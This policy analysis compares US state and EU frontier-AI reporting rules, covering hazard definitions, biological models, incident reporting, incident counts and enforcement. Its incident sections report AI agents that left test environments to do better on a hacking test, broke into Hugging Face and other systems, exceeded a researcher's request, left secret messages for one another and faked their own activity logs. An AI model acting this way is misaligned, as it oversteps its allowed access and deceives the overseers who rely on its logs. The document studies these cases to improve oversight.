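### Two lists of hazards

The California, New York and Illinois laws list nearly the same hazards. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical". In Europe, companies that sign the Code must always assess four specified risks and look for others, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

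| Hazard | US state laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Attacks and accidents that a model makes much easier or more harmful |
| Cyberattack | Attack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those where a model helps human attackers |
| Other serious crime | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight | Not a specified risk |
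| Loss of control | Model evades the control of its developer or user | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers |
| Anything else | Not required | Other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No fixed number |

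The two lists differ even where they name the same hazard. In AGORA's text of SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, this excludes an attack in which a criminal gang directs the model at every step, because the gang is supervising it. A developer could therefore find that its model makes skilled hackers much faster and leave that finding out of its Californian assessment.

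Suppose Company A sells its model only in the US, while Company B also sells in Europe and publishes one report for both markets. Both companies' models can help gangs break into networks and can change voters' opinions. Only Company B's report discusses these dangers, yet each report covers everything its company is required to disclose. A reader would probably conclude that Company B's model was more dangerous.

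Lawmakers could fix this without agreeing on which hazards require safeguards. Every report could use the same combined list of hazards and mark each one "assessed" or "not assessed", with a reason. For example, Company A could mark manipulation "not assessed" and explain that California doesn't require an assessment of it. Readers would then know not to take the lack of findings as evidence of low risk.

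### Different evidence for each hazard

Developers can't publish most of their questions about biological weapons without helping attackers, and nobody can check a model's advice by building the weapon. Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as exam questions and laboratory work with harmless organisms. Still, this is one of the easier hazards to standardize. McCaslin and colleagues began their STREAM standard with chemical and biological tests partly because experts seem to agree more on danger thresholds for these than for many other hazards.

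Cyber tests are easier to score than biological ones because a program can check whether the model has read a hidden file or taken over a machine. Testers can therefore run many attempts without paying experts to grade them. Unlike a dangerous pathogen, a software flaw can be fixed. Developers must keep the details of a new flaw secret at first, but they can usually publish them after the software's maker has fixed it.

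For loss of control, testers need to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Suppose a company sees no sabotage in 300 test runs that are independent and resemble real use. A model with a 1 percent sabotage rate would produce that result about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the company can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 percent. If it gives the model 100,000 tasks a day, it can't rule out about 1,000 acts of sabotage a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without sabotage.

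The formula also fails if the model behaves better because it recognizes the tests. The company therefore has to add an argument, for instance that its monitoring would catch sabotage before it did damage. Readers can compare two companies' counts fairly easily, but they have to judge each argument separately.

Researchers can measure manipulation by asking people about their beliefs before and after they talk to a model. The harm depends heavily on how many people use the model. If talking to a model changes the voting intentions of 1 percent of its users, a model with 20,000 users affects 200 people, and one with 200 million users affects two million.

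The modules should therefore ask for different things:

| Module | What to add to the common fields | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Steps from planning to release that the tests covered; specialized tools the model could use; findings left out because the information was already public | All of this in general terms, with a statement from an independent body that has seen the questions |
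| Cyberattack | Amount of human help; whether anyone defended the target; number of unknown flaws found | All of this at once, and technical details after the flaws are fixed |
| Loss of control | Number of runs and of attempts at sabotage or evasion; signs that the model recognized a test; argument that the controls would work | Counts and an outline of the argument |
| Manipulation | Size and duration of the change in beliefs; who took part; number of users | All of this, with the number of users as a range |

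The weapons module asks about public information because the state laws exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Two developers could see the same answer from a model and disagree about whether a textbook would have been just as helpful.

The common fields remain comparable across hazards. For example, a reader could see that a company's outside evaluators spent 60 working days on biology and two on manipulation, and check whether a competitor made the same choice. But a score of 40 percent on a virology test can't be compared with 40 percent on a hacking test, so a regulator shouldn't average the modules into one safety score.

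### Specialized biological models

A biological design model can be dangerous in one field while having little general ability. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 family of models, for example, predicts the rest of a protein from part of its sequence, structure or function. Researchers can use it to design new medicines, but someone might also use it to design a harmful protein.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponization. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and have no experimental support. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real risk. This evidence is enough to justify asking developers for an assessment, but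 not enough to assume that the model is dangerous.

Sources disagree about which version of ESM3 took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. Qureshi and colleagues give this figure for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, while Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, gives roughly the same figure for the largest, which has 98 billion. Epoch AI estimates training operations by multiplying parameters by training tokens and then by six. With the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for the smallest version and 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest, so the published figure is much more likely to belong to the largest.

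Even the large model used only about a ninth of the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a 93rd of that needed to reach the American one. But lowering the thresholds wouldn't be enough, because SB 53 applies only to foundation models, and a model that works only with proteins is probably too specialized to qualify.

The EU has a similar problem. The AI Act's criteria for designating models below the computing threshold mention biological sequences, but they apply only to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text.

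Hopkins argues that protein sequences could count as language, since the guidelines don't specify human language. Qureshi and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, which refer to speech and exclude models of physical systems. Their reading seems closer to the text. Hopkins also points to an exception for models that show "significant generality" without meeting the usual test, which is a more promising argument. But neither reading of "language" would bring the small version of ESM3 under the guidelines if it really took only 6.5 × 10^21 operations to train. Anyone can download that version, whereas the larger ones are available only through a filtered online service.

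The US briefly had a reporting rule designed for these models. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The large version of ESM3 would have exceeded it. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and none of the state laws that followed has a separate threshold for biology.

Several authors have proposed replacements:

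| Proposal | How it would cover biological models |
|---|---|
| Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with outside experts to define capabilities that trigger further review |
| Pannu (2025), in testimony to Congress | Congress authorizes CAISI to define a narrow group of risky biological models for targeted assessment |
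| Hopkins | The EU's AI Office clarifies that its guidelines cover these models |
| Qureshi and colleagues | The Commission designates ESM3 and revises its guidelines; amending the Act or using other EU laws are further options |

A duty for these models would often fall on universities. Rivera warns that academic groups build many of the tools and couldn't afford a system to control who uses them. Some protein designers also argue that a design on a computer isn't a hazard until someone makes it in a laboratory. Rivera agrees that a design alone can't hurt anyone, but responds that better models may soon need less laboratory testing and that spotting a threat at the design stage is safer.

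Congress may act on the laboratory stage first. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes a bipartisan bill that would require screening when companies make DNA to order. Such screening isn't yet mandatory across the whole private market, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The bill would help keep a design from becoming a weapon, but its screening requirement would apply to DNA makers and wouldn't reveal what a new biological model can do.

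Hazard modules would make a reporting duty much easier to meet. A university with a protein model could complete the common fields and the biology module and skip the rest, because its model can't hack networks or persuade voters. CAISI or a similar body would publish a short list of worrying capabilities, and only developers whose models might have them would need to report, which would exempt most academic tools.

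The module must also cover general models used in combination with biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these tools as parts of increasingly automated workflows. A general model might operate such a tool for a novice who couldn't use it alone. If the model's developer tests it without the tool, and the tool's developer doesn't have to report, neither developer will report what the model and tool can do together.

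### What sustainability reporting learned

Companies already use both universal and industry-specific standards to report on sustainability. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) has universal standards for organizations of any kind, and each organization reports on the topics where it most affects people and the environment. GRI has since added standards for a few industries, such as coal and mining. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) instead published separate standards for 77 industries in 2018, each with topics likely to matter to investors. These topics include data security and financial inclusion for banks, and emissions and coal ash for electricity companies.

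The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) combined the two approaches in 2023. Companies that use its standards report greenhouse gas emissions by a common method if climate risks are material to them. They must also consider whether SASB's topics for their industry apply, and they may consult GRI's standards. An investor can therefore compare a bank's emissions with an electricity company's, but can compare coal ash only among companies that produce it.

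Reports from companies in the same industry aren't always comparable. Boiral and Henri (2017), in *Is Sustainability Performance Comparable?*, studied mining companies that followed GRI's guidelines and found that readers couldn't reliably compare their performance, partly because the companies measured and presented the same indicators differently.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, examined why six agencies gave the same companies different sustainability ratings. Differences in measurement explained 56 percent of the disagreement, topics covered 38 percent, and weighting 6 percent. Ratings aren't the same as companies' own reports, and the percentages may be quite different for AI. But the result suggests that a common list of hazards would make developers' reports much easier to compare, though differences in how they measure each hazard would remain a large problem.

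Evidence that industry lists identify the most important topics is disputed. Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2016), in *Corporate Sustainability*, found that companies that did well on SASB's topics for their industry had better stock returns than those that did badly. Berchicci and King later reanalyzed the finding and concluded it was probably a statistical artifact.

SASB wrote separate standards because a bank and a power station create different risks. Frontier developers are in the same industry and build similar products, so they can all complete the same hazard modules. The case for separate standards is much stronger for businesses that use the developers' models.

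### One model in a hospital and a bank

Suppose Alder, the large developer from the earlier example, sells access to its general-purpose model. A software company uses the model in a tool that summarizes patient records for a hospital. A bank uses it to read loan applicants' documents. Alder then releases an update that makes the model sometimes leave lines out of long tables. The hospital's tool omits an allergy and a patient is seriously injured. The bank's system omits some applicants' second incomes, so the bank wrongly refuses 300 loans.

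Under US rules, the reports would look roughly like this:

| Who | What they report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | A new model report, but only if the update is a substantial modification | The public |
| Hospital | The injury, within 10 working days, if the tool is a medical device | The software company, and also the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the patient dies |
| Software company | The injury, within 30 days, if the tool is a medical device | The FDA |
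| Bank | The refusal, generally within 30 days of a complete application, with the reasons or notice of the right to ask for them | Each applicant |
| Bank | Nothing about the faulty update, unless it also causes a serious computer-security incident, which the bank must report within 36 hours | Its federal banking regulator |

Alder doesn't have to file an incident report with California, because an omitted line isn't a loss of control, a theft of model weights or any other event listed in AGORA's text of the definition. The FDA might not receive a report either, because software that makes recommendations to doctors often isn't a medical device if the doctors can check the basis themselves.

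Some of the work is duplicated. The hospital and the software company both report the same injury, which is useful because the hospital knows what happened to the patient and the software company knows how the tool works. It is more wasteful for the software company and the bank to ask Alder the same questions about the model and then run the same tests.

Neither the FDA nor the bank's applicants would learn that one update caused both problems. The report the FDA receives on the hospital's tool might not mention Alder's model, and the bank would wrongly tell its applicants that their income was too low. Alder might work out the cause from customers' complaints, but none of these rules requires it to tell the regulators.

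There are still good reasons to leave use-specific risks to industry regulators. The FDA knows which errors injure patients, and banking regulators can inspect a bank's lending. They also have authority over the businesses that decide how to use the model. Alder may not know that a customer is using its model to summarize medical records, so requiring it to report on every use would mostly produce guesses.

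But each industry regulator sees only part of the problem. If an update causes a few errors in each of 20 industries, all 20 regulators may decide the errors aren't worth investigating. They may also lack the access and expertise to test Alder's model, and would waste money if each tried to build its own team of AI specialists.

It would be best for industry regulators to handle harms from particular uses and for the agency that receives model reports to handle the model itself. To connect the two systems, every industry report on an AI error would name the exact model version, and a developer that discovered a serious fault in a version would have to tell the agency and the customers using it. The FDA and the banking regulator could then search for other reports on the same version.

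New York is well placed to try this for banks, because its frontier AI office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises state-chartered banks. The office would need an arrangement with another department to do the same for hospitals.

The EU AI Act shows how to reduce duplicate reports. Once its rules for high-risk uses apply, companies will have to report serious incidents. But if medical device law already covers an AI device, the company will have to report again under the AI Act only when the incident violates fundamental rights.

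Some uses of AI have no industry regulator. Companion chatbots, for instance, have no obvious equivalent of the FDA, so the agency that receives model reports would also have to accept reports of harm from these products.

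## Reporting incidents

Incident reports cover what went wrong, while safety frameworks and model reports describe how a developer expects its models to behave. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and the break-in was apparently a way to do better on the test. California's incident-reporting duty was already in force, but a state official testified that it didn't apply to this case.

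### What counts as a critical safety incident

AGORA's text of SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table applies each of them to the Hugging Face case.

| Kind of incident | Harm or risk required | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them | Death or bodily injury | No known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk that materializes | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Limited cost, no known injuries |
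| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

On a plain reading, the injury requirement has the strange result that a developer wouldn't have to tell California if a foreign spy agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model, unless somebody got hurt.

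Deception is the only kind of incident that doesn't require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the Hugging Face case met this part of the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found every element uncertain. When they wrote in July, public accounts didn't reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR partly answered that question in an investigation published in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the case involved deception.

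Commentators disagree about whether the law's exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on set tasks, not an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself.

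An earlier case at Anthropic would be harder to classify. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape but apparently not for the internet route.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the Hugging Face case a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. Someone could argue that it still meets the requirement, because about 700 agents joined the attack, and agents that work together and falsify their logs are more likely to evade human control in a worse situation. But showing that the risk increased requires an earlier estimate to compare it with, which usually only the developer has.

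At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR published its findings about two weeks later. These reports to the state are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one anyway. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the incident under other laws.

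New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in January.

### Proposals for a wider definition

In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting November report would extend the reporting duty to cases like the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting".

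OpenAI also wants a change, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal. The proposal concerns conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face case but probably not agents that flood a public website with posts. As quoted, the proposal would require developers to *monitor* models for such incidents, which isn't the same as requiring them to report the incidents.

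Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. These would include unexpected behavior, security failures, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, model theft, and loss of control even when it causes no harm. The purpose is right, but "unexpected" is a poor legal test, because a company that had predicted a model's escape could argue that it had nothing to report.

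A list of observable events would be easier to apply in the same way at every company. For example, the rules could require a developer to report each time a model enters an outside system without permission, alters a record of its own activity, or keeps running after an order to stop. Officials could then decide which cases were alarming.

### When the clock starts

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the Office.

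New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident. In Illinois, the period begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the National Law Review. Illinois also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose imminent danger. California's November report recommends cutting the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters.

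The EU Code sets deadlines by the type of harm. They run from the time the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

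The company must then update the report at least every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must report a cyberattack sooner than a death, presumably because an attack can spread while the company investigates.

The date a reporting period starts can affect the deadline more than the length of the period. Suppose a monitoring system flags strange activity on 1 March. On 4 March engineers find that a model has altered its logs, and on 20 March reviewers conclude that this was deception and increased catastrophic risk. If the engineers' finding supports a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the Illinois report is due on 7 March. A company that dates its "discovery" from the end of the review could wait until 4 April to report to California.

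The OpenAI case was similar. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If that activity had met the legal definition, the company and the state could have disagreed by weeks about when the 15 days began. A better rule would start the 15 days when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and let it send a short notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases where an immediate full report would interfere with containing the problem.

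### What a developer files, and who learns of it

California's form must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers and members of the public can file through a secure portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

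A complete description could be as short as "During an internal test, agents evaded our monitoring and entered another company's systems." An official reading it would not know which model was involved, how long the agents were outside the developer's control, or whether the developer or the other company noticed first. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

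Arnold and Llerena write that a useful report would explain, among other things, how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, which safeguards were off, how the company detected the breach, and how soon it warned those affected. The EU Code already requires much of this, including the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the cause. If California required the same information, a company could prepare one account for both governments, and officials could compare how long different companies took to notice a problem.

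Officials must weigh risks such as the loss of trade secrets before they pass a report to the legislature or the governor. Even then, the legislature and governor may receive a redacted version, according to CalMatters (2025). SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the victim. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

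It's also unclear how much the Office of Emergency Services could do about a worrying report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

### Incidents that companies disclosed in 2026

SB 53 does not appear to have required any of the disclosures below. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that neither OpenAI's break-in nor the similar cases at Anthropic and Meta triggered the law, and Mission Local reports the same about the wiki case. A dash means that the accounts named in this section do not give the date.

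| Company and incident | Happened | Company discovered it | Company disclosed it | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents entered Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Voluntary, after Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July |
| OpenAI: an unreleased model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code | — | — | 20 July | Voluntary |
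| OpenAI: agents took over a German wiki | May | — | 5 September | Outside researchers published their findings |
| Anthropic: models entered three organizations' systems | From April | — | 30 July | Voluntary |
| Meta: models gained access to outside systems | — | — | Days after OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement | Voluntary |
| Google: no such incident disclosed when KQED reported in July | — | — | — | — |

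The dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from the company's August technical report. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it and eight days after the attack ended. But according to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, 56 days before the announcement.

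The wiki case took much longer to become public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Even if the posts appeared at the end of May, the delay was more than three months. Anthropic's earliest case also took at least three months to become public.

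These delays can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI had both the shortest delay and one of the longest, and a long delay could mean that a company hid an incident or didn't notice it. Anthropic might have announced its cases the day after finding them or withheld them for weeks. Every incident report should therefore give the dates of the event, the first alert, the discovery and the disclosure.

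### Why incident counts mislead

A company that searches its logs will find more incidents than one that doesn't. KQED makes this point about Google DeepMind, Meta and others, which disclosed no incidents in July but may still have had some. Meta disclosed its cases days later. When California's attorney general cited "80 known incidents" in his case against OpenAI, the company replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That may be true, but without figures from the other labs, outsiders can't tell whether 80 is a lot.

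Take two invented companies that run their agents for the same number of hours. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 10 million |
| Incidents that really happened | 20 | 50 |
| Share of activity reviewed | 50% | 5% |
| Share of incidents caught in the reviewed activity | 80% | 80% |
| Incidents found and reported | 8 | 2 |

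Company A reports four times as many incidents, although Company B has two and a half times as many. With the other figures in the table, a reader can correct for this:

Estimated rate = incidents reported / (agent-hours × share reviewed × share caught)

For Company A this gives 8 / (10 million × 0.5 × 0.8), or 2 incidents per million agent-hours. For Company B it gives 5 per million.

The corrected figures are still uncertain because the counts are small. If incidents occur independently, the 95 percent interval is about 0.9 to 3.9 per million for Company A and 0.6 to 18 for Company B. The formula also assumes that the reviewed activity is typical. A company that reviews mainly its riskiest tests will find more incidents per hour reviewed, so it needs to state how it chose what to review.

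A fair comparison would need these figures from each company:

| Figure | Reason |
|---|---|
| Agent-hours, or number of actions | More activity gives more chances for something to go wrong |
| Share of activity reviewed, and how the company chose it | Unreviewed incidents don't appear in the count |
| Share of planted test cases that the monitoring caught | Weak monitoring lowers the count |
| Hours with internet access, and with safeguards off | These conditions make a serious incident more likely |
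| Counting rule | The Hugging Face case could count as one attack or as about 700 agents misbehaving |

Hospitals have also had a problem with unreported incidents for decades. In *"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared ways of finding harm to patients, using 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Staff had voluntarily reported 4 cases, while reviewers who searched the records for warning signs found 354.

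A high number of reported incidents isn't necessarily a bad sign. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analyzed almost six million reports from English hospitals and found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate. Reporting rates were higher where staff believed that reports would stay confidential and that someone would act on them. AI companies differ from hospitals in many ways, but their incident counts are hard to compare for the same reason, which is that the people who file the reports also decide how hard to look for incidents.

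### California's annual totals

The annual summary due from January 2027 covers incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since its previous report, so an incident in December could appear in the following year's total.

Anonymous totals prevent the public from comparing companies. If the Office reported six incidents, one company might have had all six, or six companies might have had one each. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition excluded what did happen, or that companies didn't comply. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

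The Office could make the totals more useful, without naming any company, by publishing how many companies filed reports and the largest number filed by a single company. The legislature could also require every large developer to file a statement each year, even if it had no incidents. Officials would then know which companies had looked for incidents and found none, and they could punish a false statement more easily than a failure to report.

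Brookings estimates that there are only five to eight large developers, so it would be hard to keep companies anonymous. Readers would recognize a famous incident from almost any description of it, and the Office might therefore publish very little. It would be better to name the company when an incident affects outsiders, once the danger has passed, and keep the name confidential when the incident stayed inside the company.

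### Near misses and flaw reports

Aviation already makes a similar distinction between accidents and near misses. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and names the airline in its public reports. Pilots and others can report near misses to a separate system run by NASA, which removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. Aviation regulators generally don't penalize pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days. This encourages reporting, but NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem can't show how common it is.

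SB 53 doesn't require developers to report near misses, but the Hugging Face case suggests that such a requirement could be valuable. If OpenAI had recognized the unintended internet access on 26 May as a near miss and reported it within 15 days, the state would have known about it by 10 June, a month before the attack. It is unclear whether officials would have acted on the report.

The main objection is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Quarterly summaries would reduce the burden. Developers would report the number of near misses of each type, with the agent-hours and review rates needed to interpret the counts, and describe only the most serious cases in detail. Arnold and Llerena also recommend letting companies anonymize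 and combine some reports, so that the law doesn't penalize the companies that look hardest for incidents.

Outsiders often find problems before the developer does, but they have no common way to report them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "flaw" as any condition that lets a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it has caused harm. An "incident" is an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a "hazard" is a condition that could lead to an incident.

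Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on one from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most of the 12 asked for the name of the model but had no standard field for its version or how the user had reached it, although developers said they needed these details to fix a flaw. A researcher who found a flaw in three companies' models might have to fill in three different forms.

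FLARE-AI is a free reporting form designed to avoid this duplication. It has up to 30 questions, 6 of them required, and shows follow-up questions only when they are relevant. It then produces a machine-readable report that the researcher can send to several developers, security organizations and incident databases at once. Longpre and colleagues developed it with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

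California could accept the same format for reports from the public. This would help officials notice when people found the same flaw in several companies' models. It wouldn't help much with a company's internal tests, which outsiders can't see. The number of reports about a company would also depend partly on how many researchers were studying its products.

### Federal rules that could replace California's

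Companies with publicly traded shares must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The disclosure is public and covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company.

Disclosures under this rule name the company and give a date, but whether an incident must be disclosed depends on its financial importance rather than its danger. An escape that cost $5 million might be material to a small company but not to one with $400 billion in revenue. A privately owned lab with the same incident wouldn't have to make this disclosure to investors.

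SB 53 allows a federal standard to replace California's incident reporting requirements. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that tells the Office it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with California's. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates California law, even if the standard is only guidance. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

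The securities rule probably couldn't qualify, because it exists to inform investors. If a suitable federal rule appeared, companies that chose to follow it might stop reporting to California, since the clause doesn't require the federal standard to include reports to the state. California's annual total could then drop from ten incidents to three just because several companies had switched. The Office should make any designation conditional on receiving a copy of each federal report, or at least a count of the reports.

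By early December 2026, Congress had considered several bills but enacted none. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would require companies to report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Department could ask companies for evidence of their precautions. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

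The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports. If its original limits on state laws stayed in the bill, California couldn't keep its own reporting rule, even if it judged the federal one to be weaker. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

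## Checking the reports and enforcing the duty

Apart from failing to report an incident, a developer can break a reporting law by publishing nothing, leaving out a required item, making a false or misleading statement, or failing to follow its own safety framework. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty for any of these, but proving each requires different evidence.

### Four breaches and how to prove them

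| Breach | Example | What the state must show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing nothing | A new model comes out without a model report | The law covers the company, and the model is new or substantially modified | The company's website and its training records |
| Omitting an item | The report doesn't mention outside evaluators | The law requires the item, and the report lacks it | The report |
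| False or misleading statement | "Outside experts found no serious risk", when they did | The statement is materially wrong, and the good-faith exception doesn't apply | Test records, emails and employees |
| Not following the framework | The company skips a test it promised | What the framework required, and what the company did | The framework and internal records |

Anyone can see that a report is missing, but the developer may argue that it didn't owe one. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes such a dispute over Google's own framework. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied,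 and later added that it had run further evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card.

Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If she's right, the public used the new model for seven days before its report appeared. Outsiders can't settle this without Google's records, but a required list of model versions and release dates would have forced Google to give a clear answer.

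Omissions are easy to prove when the law requires developers to answer a specific question, but much harder to prove when it requires a "summary" and doesn't define the word.

SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company writes that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, and researchers show a month later that it can. The company is liable only if it made the claim in bad faith or had no reasonable basis for it at the time. The state would need the company's test results to determine whether either was true.

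The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework and skips a required safeguard could still owe a penalty.

### The incentive to promise less

Suppose Company A promises in its framework to allow at least 20 working days of outside testing before each release, while Company B promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". Both release a model after five days of outside testing. Only Company A has broken the law, although both did the same thing. Company A's lawyers would probably advise it to remove the number from next year's framework, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the new version and a justification.

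A defender of this system could reply that vague promises damage a company's reputation, and outside graders do notice them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one.

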